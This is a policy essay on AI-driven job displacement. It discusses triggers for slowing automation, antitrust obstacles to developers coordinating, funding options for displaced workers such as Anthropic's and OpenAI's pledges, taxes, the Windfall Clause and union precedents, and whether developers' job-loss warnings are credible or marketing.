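A late trigger works best if displacement is gradual, because legislators can see it coming. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms combine people and AI, shows that gradual displacement isn't guaranteed. It derives conditions under which employment changes smoothly as AI improves, and contrasts this with sudden displacement. In a sudden transition, unemployment might pass 10 percent after employers had already reorganized. A limit on further job cuts would not restore the jobs already lost, such as those in a claims department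 that an insurer had closed the year before.

The economic models also support acting early. Lehr and Restrepo's tax is highest in the first decade, when most affected workers are still in their old jobs, and Beraja and Zorzi's begins immediately. Anthropic cites Korinek and Stiglitz in support of steering or sequencing AI's rollout, but in their 2026 paper they find that steering becomes less useful once labor has lost enough of its value. Unemployment might reach 10 percent before or after that point.

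Anthropic recognizes part of the difficulty. It suggests watching wages, labor force participation and labor's share of income alongside unemployment, and it complains that the triggers for extending unemployment insurance "can fire late and unevenly". It also wants governments to design their responses in advance, which would help because Amodei estimates that Congress can take several years to act.

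A late trigger protects against false alarms, which matter when economists still disagree about whether AI has displaced anyone. An earlier trigger would therefore need to start with a mild, temporary measure, such as a small tax on automated work that expires unless Congress renews it.

The trigger could depend on how fast unemployment rises, not how high it is. The economist Claudia Sahm's indicator, for example, signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. If AI displaced a tenth of workers in two years, the indicator would reach that threshold within a few months. If the same losses took ten years, it might never reach it, but there would also be less need for a slowdown. The indicator gave an apparent false alarm in 2024, and it can't distinguish AI from other causes. A government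 could reduce both problems by also requiring unemployment to rise faster in occupations exposed to AI than in others.

### The antitrust obstacle

If slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage, several could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead or chair rival developers, publicly agreed with him the same day.

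Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. A court would first have to decide whether these public statements amounted to an agreement.

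The plaintiffs oppose "collective restraint" but don't object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House to regulate AI. So even by the plaintiffs' account, developers may lobby for the uniform pacing rules that Anthropic says it would support.

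A private agreement among developers to delay their models may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is to protect jobs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because antitrust law doesn't let competitors restrict competition on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Courts would probably reject a similar defense from AI developers, since the delay would harm their customers to benefit people outside the market for AI.

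Huamani reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. But he was asking about safety, and permission to discuss dangerous capabilities would not necessarily cover an agreement about employment. A slowdown for safety reasons could still give workers more time, particularly if it slowed the automation of AI research.

Unions have more freedom than developers to agree to slow automation because US law exempts most collective bargaining from antitrust rules. In February 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals in order to protect jobs. But few American office workers belong to a union that could negotiate something similar.

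### The cost of delay and calls for a halt

Delaying a general-purpose model also delays its benefits. The same model that lets an insurer replace its clerks may also help a laboratory find a drug, and patients who need the drug can't wait for the insurance industry to adjust. Amodei expects AI to greatly increase the number of new drug candidates and help treat diseases that have no treatment now. Limiting the automation of particular kinds of office work would put fewer of these benefits at risk than delaying the release.

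The financial cost of delay may fall mainly on investors. In the extreme scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues modeled for the Anthropic Institute, the economy produces $132 for every $100 it would otherwise produce. But workers as a group receive $59.40 instead of $60, while owners of capital receive $72.60 instead of $40. Postponing this growth would cost workers almost nothing in total pay, unless the government had planned to tax the gains and share them. In a milder scenario, where labor kept most of its share, workers would lose more from a delay.

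Some politicians want to stop AI's expansion altogether. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building AI data centers, citing the threat to jobs among other reasons. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties. A moratorium would be easier to enforce than rules on layoffs, because data centers are hard to hide and employers can easily deny that AI caused a job cut.

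But a moratorium would be an indirect way to protect workers. Employers could keep automating with the models and data centers that already exist, and developers could build new ones abroad. Scarcer computing power would raise the price of AI for hospitals and schools as well as for companies replacing their staff. It would also make existing data centers more profitable. A tax could raise the price of automated work by the same amount, and the government could spend the revenue on displaced workers.

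## Who pays for displaced workers

Even a well-designed slowdown would leave some people out of work, and they would need an income while they looked for new jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI want the gains from AI to be widely shared, and both pay for research on how to share them. Anthropic has also promised some of its own stock. In both companies' proposals, though, governments would organize most of the support.

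How far workers can rely on a developer's contribution depends on its legal form. A developer that gives voluntarily chooses the amount and can stop at any time. If it signs a contract that somebody else can enforce, it has to pay even if its managers change their minds. A legislature can also tax the developer and its rivals, whether or not they agree.

### What a year of support would cost

The low end of Amodei's May 2025 forecast was 10 percent unemployment. In a US labor force of roughly 172 million, a rise to that level from November's 4.0 percent would put about 10 million more people out of work. Giving each of them $30,000 a year would cost about $300 billion.

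Unemployment insurance would cover part of the cost of supporting displaced workers. But fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive it in normal times, and graduates who have never had a job don't qualify.

The US federal government can afford $300 billion, which is about 4 percent of what it spends in a year. Unemployment programs paid out roughly $900 billion during the pandemic and its aftermath. No AI developer could pay $300 billion every year from its current income. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year, and most of that presumably goes to computing power and staff.

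### What Anthropic has committed

In June 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund. The money will pay for research on how to support workers, not the support itself. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can pay for about 7 to 40 projects of that size. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't.

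Some displaced workers might receive money by taking part in trials. Anthropic is willing to fund trials of long-term basic income and guaranteed jobs. It also suggests a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected programs to test how well they would work during mass job loss. If the company spent its whole $200 million fund on support instead, it could pay 10 million people for less than six hours. Research may well be the better use of the money. If it improved the value of a $300 billion program by even 1 percent, the gain would be $3 billion, 15 times the fund's cost.

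Anthropic announced a much larger commitment in October. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. It gave the labor market as one example of what the Fund might address, possibly through "direct distributions to specific populations". Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cites a press estimate that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its November offering price. At that valuation, 5 percent is worth about $75 billion, so the Fund could support 10 million people for three months by selling all its shares.

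The board may add another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. Liu (2026) reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline. The Fund's share also depends on how the increases are counted. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company's value doubles to $3 trillion. If each step is half of the original baseline, the increase counts as two steps, and the Fund could hold 9 percent, worth $270 billion. If each step is 50 percent above the last, it counts as only one, and the Fund could hold 7 percent, worth $210 billion.

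Linking the contribution to the company's value makes some sense, because a developer whose models replace many workers will probably be worth more. But if a rival's models replace those workers instead, Anthropic's value might fall just as more people need help.

Displaced workers also have no way to enforce the commitment. Anthropic wholly owns the company that will hold the shares, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in late October that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money. Other shareholders would bear the cost when the Fund sold or gave away shares, because each would own a smaller part of the company. The board's discretion is somewhat more reassuring than usual because, under the structure in Anthropic's S-1, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose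 a majority of the directors.

Anthropic says roughly 20 percent of its shares are dedicated to the public good. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), this figure combines the new Fund with earlier commitments. The founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. Only part of that 20 percent, if any, will go to people who have lost work to AI.

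### When Anthropic thinks governments should pay

Anthropic organized its June 2026 policy framework around three levels of unemployment.

| US unemployment | Main measures | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with rapid job changes | Wage insurance, training grants, investment accounts for all Americans | Government, possibly with shares in AI companies |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments for people without other benefits | Government |
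| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps a basic income or a public wealth fund | Government, perhaps through new taxes on capital, consumption or AI |

The monthly payments at 10 percent would fill a serious gap because they would also go to new job seekers, such as graduates, who had searched for some time without finding work.

The investment accounts would help more slowly. The federal government already puts money into accounts for newborns, and Anthropic would extend them to working-age adults, who could withdraw money to retrain or move. An account that starts with $1,000 and grows by 5 percent a year would hold $1,216 after four years. Anthropic concedes that the accounts can't compensate for job losses that happen soon, so it wants to start them before the losses are visible.

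Anthropic discusses new taxes on AI only for its most severe scenario, in which unemployment exceeds its historical peak, but it doesn't specify which peak. US unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933. If the company means the 1933 peak, Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment could come true without reaching that scenario. Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it proposes no tax rate and is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario.

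### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's main proposal is for the public to own part of the AI economy through a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and it could pay the returns to every citizen. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on April 6, describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In a passage The Decoder quotes, OpenAI admitted that the gains from AI might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI also proposed safety-net programs that respond quickly.

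OpenAI did not say who would pay into the fund, and asked companies and policymakers to work that out together. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Altman has elsewhere suggested that companies above a certain value hand over 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares. This would be a tax, and companies outside AI would pay it too. For Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion, the first payment would be worth $37.5 billion. After ten years, a fund that kept its shares would own about 22 percent of the company.

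A wealth fund is a poor way to replace a lost salary. A fund paying out 4 percent of its value each year would need $7.5 trillion to distribute $300 billion. Split equally among some 340 million people, the $300 billion would come to about $880 each, and a displaced clerk would receive the same amount as a surgeon with a secure job. Alaska has run such a fund on oil revenue since the 1970s, and residents treat its yearly dividend as a supplement to their income. To support people who have lost their jobs, a legislature would have to reserve some of the returns for them.

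OpenAI has also given small grants. In August, its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 projects that would share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, will use its grant partly to design "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when an entire occupation changes. It could fill the gap in private insurance that Lee and Zeckhauser identified. Other grants went to projects with little connection to displaced workers, such as one on patient records in Brazilian hospitals. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027.

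### Talks about public stakes in AI companies

Politicians took up the idea of public ownership in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund on June 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Altman had met Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in companies like OpenAI, and that the companies' shares would go into such a fund. On June 10, President Trump said he would soon meet AI executives to talk about "giving back something to the public", which he thought would make the public "very rich".

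Neither set of talks had produced a law by early December. If companies gave shares voluntarily, how much each gave would depend on its generosity, and a developer that refused would give up nothing. A tax could require the same percentage from all of them.

### Taxes on AI use

A tax on AI use would raise money from developers or their customers as the technology spread. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reviews several versions without endorsing any. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest studying a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and developers usually charge for. They think it might suit an economy in which people are still the main consumers. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might work better, because fewer tokens would be sold to people.

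OpenAI's April paper also proposed a levy on firms that cut costs by replacing people with automated systems, and a shift from payroll taxes toward taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence*. Employers would pay the levy, so OpenAI would pay it directly only when it replaced its own workers.

A tax on automated work is harder to collect than a tax on tokens, because officials have to show that a machine replaced a person. Employers already report this unreliably on forms, even when nothing is at stake. A token tax avoids this problem, but it taxes an insurer that dismisses its clerks at the same rate as a hospital that uses AI to save its nurses time.

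Existing tax law may also encourage employers to automate. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, points out that US businesses can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but face restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers. An employer can give a worker at most $5,250 a year in tax-free educational assistance. Removing these restrictions would help workers without a new tax on AI, though it would reduce government revenue.

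### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for a developer to bind itself is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Before becoming enormously profitable, a company would sign a contract to give away part of any profits above a very high level. Committing early should be easier because the company is promising money it doesn't have and may never earn.

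O'Keefe and colleagues measure a company's profits as a share of world output. In their illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits from there to 1 percent of output, 20 percent on profits from there to 10 percent of output, and 50 percent on anything higher. With a world economy of about $120 trillion, payments begin at a yearly profit of $120 billion. A company that earned $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion, and one that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

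Anthropic's revenue, let alone its profit, is well below the first threshold. The Clause is designed for a future in which a few companies receive a large part of the world's income, so it would probably pay nothing during the first years of job losses. Its payments are also meant to benefit humanity in general, so displaced workers would have no special claim to them.

No leading developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, and OpenAI has already replaced a similar promise. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit that controlled it. A restructuring in 2025 removed the cap. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent, which the company then valued at around $130 billion, but it lost its claim to the excess returns, which would have mattered most if OpenAI's profits had become enormous.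 To prevent such changes, a Windfall Clause would need to give a party outside the company the right to refuse them.

The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives it | Binding? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research fund | Anthropic | Approval of a grant | Research institutions | A public pledge | Applications opened in July |
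| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Company's decision; more shares if its value rises | Not yet specified | No outside beneficiary can enforce it | Stockholders' approval still pending in late October |
| Anthropic's three-level framework | Mainly taxpayers | Unemployment | Workers, job seekers and families | No | A proposal |
| OpenAI's grants | OpenAI | Selection by OpenAI | Research and policy groups | After an award | $1 million awarded to 14 projects |
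| Public wealth fund or public stakes | Undecided | A law or agreement | All citizens | If a law requires it | Not enacted |
| Tax on tokens, computing power or automation | Developers or employers, and their customers | AI use or job cuts | Whoever the legislature chooses | Yes | Not enacted |
| Windfall Clause | Developers that sign | Extremely high profits | Humanity in general | Yes, once signed | No leading developer known to have signed |

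Neither company has announced any income support for displaced workers under these plans. Anthropic is also spending $150 million on a fellowship program that will give some early-career professionals paid work, but it is not a program for people who have lost jobs to AI.

### Two agreements in which employers paid

American employers have paid for the effects of automation before, under agreements negotiated with unions. In 1959 the meatpacker Armour closed several outdated plants and laid off about 5,000 people. That September, it agreed with its two main unions to set up an Automation Fund. Armour contributed one cent per hundred pounds of meat it shipped, up to $500,000. A committee of four company representatives, four union representatives and a neutral chairman decided how to spend the money.

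The fund came to $100 for each worker Armour had just laid off, or just over $1,000 in today's money. It was meant for studies and experiments, much like Anthropic's research fund, and its first large experiment went badly. When Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant in 1960, the committee offered retraining to more than 400 workers. About 170 took aptitude tests, and the testers judged only about 60 of them likely to benefit from a course. Many of the others were older people with little schooling who had spent their working lives in meatpacking.

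The results changed what the unions asked for. In 1961 they negotiated the right for workers to transfer to other Armour plants, and a weekly payment while they waited for a transfer. The committee also put staff in plants that closed later to help people find jobs. Its work had some value, but without jobs for people to move into, a small fund did little for most of the workers in Oklahoma City.

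West Coast longshoremen got far more. They loaded ships by hand under rules that limited the weight of each load and required employers to use large crews. In October 1960 their union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers change these rules and bring in machines. In return, employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years.

The money paid for early retirement and a guarantee of weekly earnings. A longshoreman who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920, more than a typical year's pay. The employers also promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman because of the new methods. The fund would top up his pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week if machines reduced the available work, but not if trade fell.

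Cargo grew so quickly that the fund never had to pay the earnings guarantee, and in 1966 the union divided the unspent money, about $13 million, among its members. The economist Paul Hartman later found that the employers had saved far more than they paid. The agreement showed that employers can compensate workers for automation and still gain substantially, at least when demand is rising. But it protected only registered men, leaving newer workers with weaker rights and people who might have joined the trade later with none.

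Bridges could negotiate these terms because his members could refuse to work the machines, and a ship in port costs its owner money every day. Most people who may lose work to AI have no such leverage. Only about 6 percent of US private-sector workers belong to a union, and those who do bargain with their employer, not with the company that built the model. A developer doesn't need a paralegal's consent to sell AI to her firm. If her firm instead loses its customers to an AI service, even a strong union couldn't help her much, because the firm would have no savings to share.

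Voting is the closest thing these workers have to the longshoremen's bargaining power. The legislature they elect can require companies to pay workers they have no contract with, and it can also cover people who have not yet started work.

### What transition programs achieve

Funding helps displaced workers only if the programs it supports are effective. The closest US precedent for helping people displaced by a specific cause is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost jobs to imports. It offered training and extended income support, but its authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

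Studies of the program disagree. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits, and found that participants still earned less after four years. They had spent much of that time in training, and they may also have joined because their prospects were worse in ways the researchers couldn't see. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman used the fact that approval was partly a matter of luck, since some government investigators approved more applications than others and workers couldn't choose their investigator. He found that workers who received training through the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

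Hyman's comparison is more convincing because groups formed by luck are less likely than groups formed by choice to differ in how strong their job seekers are. But the program required officials to decide whether trade had contributed to each layoff. Under the same rule, a program for AI would require them to decide whether AI had contributed, which is often unclear. Such a program could instead help everyone who loses a job in an occupation where employment is falling quickly.

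Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have proposed an AI version of the trade program, called Automation Adjustment Assistance. It would start with a similar budget, about $700 million a year, and grow if displacement increased. That initial budget would provide $30,000 each for about 23,000 people, but only $70 each for 10 million, so the rule for expanding the program would matter much more than the starting amount.

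Wage insurance has produced better results in the United States. Under the trade program, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years, if they earned less than $50,000. A claims clerk who went from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would lose $24,000 over two years and receive the $10,000 maximum. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner. The program paid for itself because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax.

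Anthropic recommends wage insurance but acknowledges that Canadian and German evidence is less encouraging. In the Canadian experiment, displaced workers could receive 75 percent of their lost pay if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Only about a fifth of them collected it, and the offer had little effect on employment. Wage insurance rewards people for accepting a job, so it can't help much if there are too few jobs. It also can't help graduates who have no previous salary.

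Traditional government retraining courses have a mixed record. Programs that work with employers in one industry have done much better in randomized trials, raising participants' earnings by anywhere from just over a tenth to more than a third. But these programs screened applicants carefully and mostly taught low-wage workers, so they might help a 50-year-old accountant less. One of the most successful trained people for entry-level technical support, and AI can now do much of that work. Before training thousands of people for an occupation, a government would want a developer's honest estimate of how much of the work its next models will be able to do.

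Extended unemployment insurance is the easiest measure to expand. Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits helped families keep paying for essentials and did little to discourage people from looking for work. But many states' computer systems could not handle the number of claims in 2020. Replacing those systems before the next surge in claims would be worthwhile even if AI never caused one.

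Nearly all of this evidence comes from periods when other industries were hiring or soon would be. A laid-off factory worker could retrain as a nurse's aide because hospitals needed aides. If AI reduced the demand for labor in most occupations at once, training would mainly change who got the remaining jobs, and displaced workers would have to rely more on income support.

### Levies on developers or general taxation

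Suppose AI replaces 10 million workers who each cost their employers $60,000 a year. The employers save $600 billion in wages and pay developers $120 billion for the AI, which leaves them $480 billion ahead. If supporting the displaced workers costs $300 billion, even a 100 percent levy on the developers' revenue would not cover it. A 50 percent tax on the whole $600 billion, including the employers' share, would cover it.

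A levy on AI developers alone will raise too little to support displaced workers whenever AI saves employers much more than they pay for it, and employers have little reason to automate otherwise. Over time, competition may pass employers' savings on to consumers as lower prices. Taxes on corporate income, capital gains and consumption can reach the gains whether they go to developers, employers or consumers, so general taxation should pay for most income support.

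Developers could also pass a levy on to customers by raising prices. Higher prices would slow automation a little, which might be welcome, but schools and hospitals would pay more for AI too. Employers could avoid the levy by running freely available models on their own computers.

General taxation has a weakness of its own, because the US government taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. This matters in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where owners of capital receive all the growth. Suppose the government taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. For every $100 the economy would otherwise have produced, tax revenue rises from $24 to $28.71 but falls from 24 percent of the economy to just under 22 percent.

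Scaled to a $30 trillion economy, the additional revenue would be about $1.4 trillion a year, more than four times the cost of supporting 10 million people. The tax system could therefore pay for their support without a special tax on AI, if growth were that strong and Congress didn't spend the money on something else. If many people lost their jobs but the economy grew little, Congress would have to borrow, raise taxes or cut other spending.

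The case for a developer levy is strongest for smaller programs with a predictable cost. A levy of 1 percent of revenue would raise about $670 million a year from Anthropic alone at its third-quarter revenue pace, nearly enough to start Automation Adjustment Assistance. Every large developer would pay the same rate, so none would be at a disadvantage to a rival that contributed less, and nobody would have to prove whose model had replaced which worker.

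A levy on AI developers to support displaced workers would have a precedent in the coal industry. Since 1978 the United States has taxed each ton of coal to finance a fund that pays benefits to miners with black lung disease when no responsible employer can pay. The tax hasn't covered the fund's costs, so the fund has borrowed billions of dollars from the Treasury. A levy on AI developers would need similar backing, since claims could rise much faster than the developers' revenue.

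US taxes would do little for people abroad, such as a call-center worker in Manila whose American client switches to AI. Only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection, according to figures Anthropic cites. Voluntary contributions from developers could do the most good in countries like the Philippines, because US legislators are unlikely to fund help for workers there and the local government may not be able to tax the developer. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund could make such payments if its rules allowed it to give abroad.

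## Whether the warnings inform policy or serve as marketing

Legislators have to decide how far to trust AI companies' forecasts of job loss before spending hundreds of billions of dollars on displaced workers. These companies sell the product they are warning about. A forecast that AI will replace half of entry-level office staff alarms the staff, but employers and investors can also read it as a sign of how much the product might be worth.

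### The marketing charge

If a country's entry-level office workers earned $500 billion a year in total, replacing half of them could save employers $250 billion a year. If a developer convinced investors that its industry would do this, and developers could charge employers a fifth of the savings, investors would expect $50 billion in annual revenue. The developer can make this case without mentioning revenue, and newspapers print the forecast for free.

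Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, argues that the warnings serve as marketing. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, quotes him as saying that AI executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". LeCun wants people to listen to economists instead, and in a social media post quoted by Capacity, he told readers to ignore Amodei, Altman and himself about job loss.

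Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks the warnings also serve to keep rivals out. In Huang's version of Amodei's position, AI will put everybody out of work, which "explains why they should be the only company building it" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Regulation can favor large companies because many of its costs are fixed. A $10 million audit would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million a year, but less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's.

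The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for a related habit, in which critics accept a company's boasts and repeat them as dangers. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea to Cory Doctorow's example of Meta, which attracts investors by claiming to be amazingly good at making people buy things. Anyone who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating its sales pitch. Vinsel was describing outsiders, whereas Anthropic makes both the boasts and the warnings itself. Amodei gave his May 2025 interview to Axios after a day onstage promoting his models' coding skills, a week after Anthropic released Claude 4. A CNN (2025) newsletter complained that his warnings "feel more like an ad than a PSA" and asked him to show his evidence.

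Some critics say that warnings that AI could kill everyone are also marketing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treats them as a demand for investment, and Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that they advertise the technology's power. The charge is more plausible for warnings of job loss, because many employers want software that can replace staff, while no customer wants software that might kill its users.

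The charge about regulation is less plausible when the warnings are about job loss. People who fear for their jobs are likely to demand taxes on AI, limits on automation and reports on layoffs. None of these would stop a new company from building models, and a tax on revenue would cost the largest developers most. Huang's complaint applies better to safety testing requirements.

Critics of the warnings have financial interests too. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that the AI boom depends on, and Amodei wants tighter controls on exporting them. When Huang dismissed fears of mass job loss, The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* asked whether he was "just talking his book". LeCun founded a company pursuing an alternative to language models. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a forecast, every jobs forecast from the industry would have to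 be dismissed.

### How Amodei replies

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that he warns about displacement to give policymakers and businesses the best chance to adapt. He rejected the view, common in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing", because he thinks people worry about AI for good reasons. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Job Risks Are Still Real* quotes him as saying in a Bloomberg interview, "The idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing." In The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), he says he discusses tax policy and new kinds of jobs in every interview, but social media users see only three-second clips.

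Amodei has also answered the accusation about keeping rivals out. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) summarizes an August post in which he said Anthropic had supported policies that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the large amounts of computing power that the best models need. He wrote that the public's low opinion of AI comes from decades of distrust in companies and governments. He said a more accurate criticism was that AI companies "haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

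Warnings can hurt a developer. They may turn voters against its data centers and encourage Congress to tax it. They may also put off customers, which would make them poor marketing. In one experiment, 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain watched a video about AI's productivity benefits, a video about its potential to displace workers, or an unrelated video. The displacement video made managers much less willing to adopt AI or recommend it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, while the productivity video had no significant effect on average. Senior executives and investors might react differently, since they stand to gain more from lower wage bills and may worry less about their own jobs.

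Amodei wrote that honesty about the risks is "no worse" for public trust than ignoring them, and may be better. If he is right, a developer that didn't believe its own warnings would also have little to lose by issuing them, so the warnings alone can't prove he is sincere.

### Why costless warnings become vague

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey. Suppose a developer privately knows what share of entry-level office jobs AI will eliminate, and outsiders think any figure from 0 to 40 percent is equally likely. The developer wants investors to believe a figure 4 points above the truth. If the true figure were 10 percent and investors took the developer literally, it would say 14. If investors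 caught on and subtracted 4 points, it would say 18, and so on until investors could learn nothing from the number.

A vague message can still be honest. Suppose the developer calls forecast job losses "small" if they are below 12 percent and "large" if they are above it. Investors assume the middle of whichever range they hear, which is 6 percent for "small" and 26 percent for "large". A developer that expects 10 percent wants them to believe 14, which is closer to 6 than to 26, so it truthfully says "small". At exactly 12 percent, it wants them to believe 16, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two words.

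The more the developer wants to exaggerate, the less it can convey. It could communicate four different sizes of job loss if it wanted to shift investors' beliefs by only 1 point, but investors would learn nothing from its messages if it wanted to shift them by 10 points or more.

A developer may also want investors to believe a high job-loss figure and legislators, who could tax the company, to believe a low one. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a public statement can be more credible than a private one in such cases, because any exaggeration that helps with one audience hurts with the other. A figure that a developer gives to Congress and to investors on the same day therefore deserves more trust than one it gives to either alone.

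A message is also more credible if the sender loses more by sending it when it is false. A numerical forecast meets this test if somebody grades it later, because exaggeration will damage the forecaster's record. A promise to help displaced workers may not meet it. A developer that promises to pay $10 billion if unemployment reaches 10 percent expects to pay $2.5 billion if it puts the chance at 25 percent. If it privately puts the chance at 2 percent, it expects to pay only $200 million. The promise is valuable to workers, but it is poor evidence of sincerity because a company expects to pay less when it doesn't believe its own warning.

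### How the developers' statements hold up

These ideas suggest checking whether a developer makes precise forecasts, tells different audiences the same thing, publishes data that undercut its message, and accepts rules and burdens that a less sincere company would avoid.

Anthropic does worst on precision. Amodei has given a range for unemployment and a period of years, but no probability. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts such vagueness from a speaker with something to sell. An honest speaker who is unsure may also be vague, but could still state a probability, as Amodei does for human extinction.

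The table compares what Anthropic's leaders and staff have said about jobs to different audiences.

| Date | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The general public, through Axios | Unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent |
| Early May 2026 | A press briefing on financial services, with the head of JPMorgan Chase | If AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the rest and produce far more |
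| Late May 2026 | An AI ethics conference at the Vatican | A "real possibility" of displacement "at very large scale" |
| June 2026 | ABC News viewers | Unemployment of 10 to 20 percent again |
| July 2026 | Readers of an essay by the company's head of economics | No significant effect yet, and no noticeable rise in unemployment expected within a year |
| October 2026 | Investors, in the S-1 | AI will transform every sector, with no figure for job losses |

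Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that the speaker at the Vatican was Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders. Bankers therefore heard a milder message than clergy and ethicists did in the same month. Amodei did warn the bankers about disruption almost immediately afterward, so the messages differed in emphasis. Lichtenberg offered two explanations for the milder tone. Either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind, or alarming talk had become too risky while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and facing uncertain regulation. Amodei's return to the old figures in June suggests that any change of mind did not last.

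The timing also counts against the simplest marketing explanation, that executives forecast job losses to raise their companies' value. If the forecasts had that effect, executives should have repeated them most often before selling shares. Rogelberg reported that Altman and Amodei both softened their forecasts as their companies prepared to go public. This suggests they thought alarming forecasts might put investors off, or at least wouldn't attract them. But it also supports a broader suspicion that commercial interests influence what developers say about jobs.

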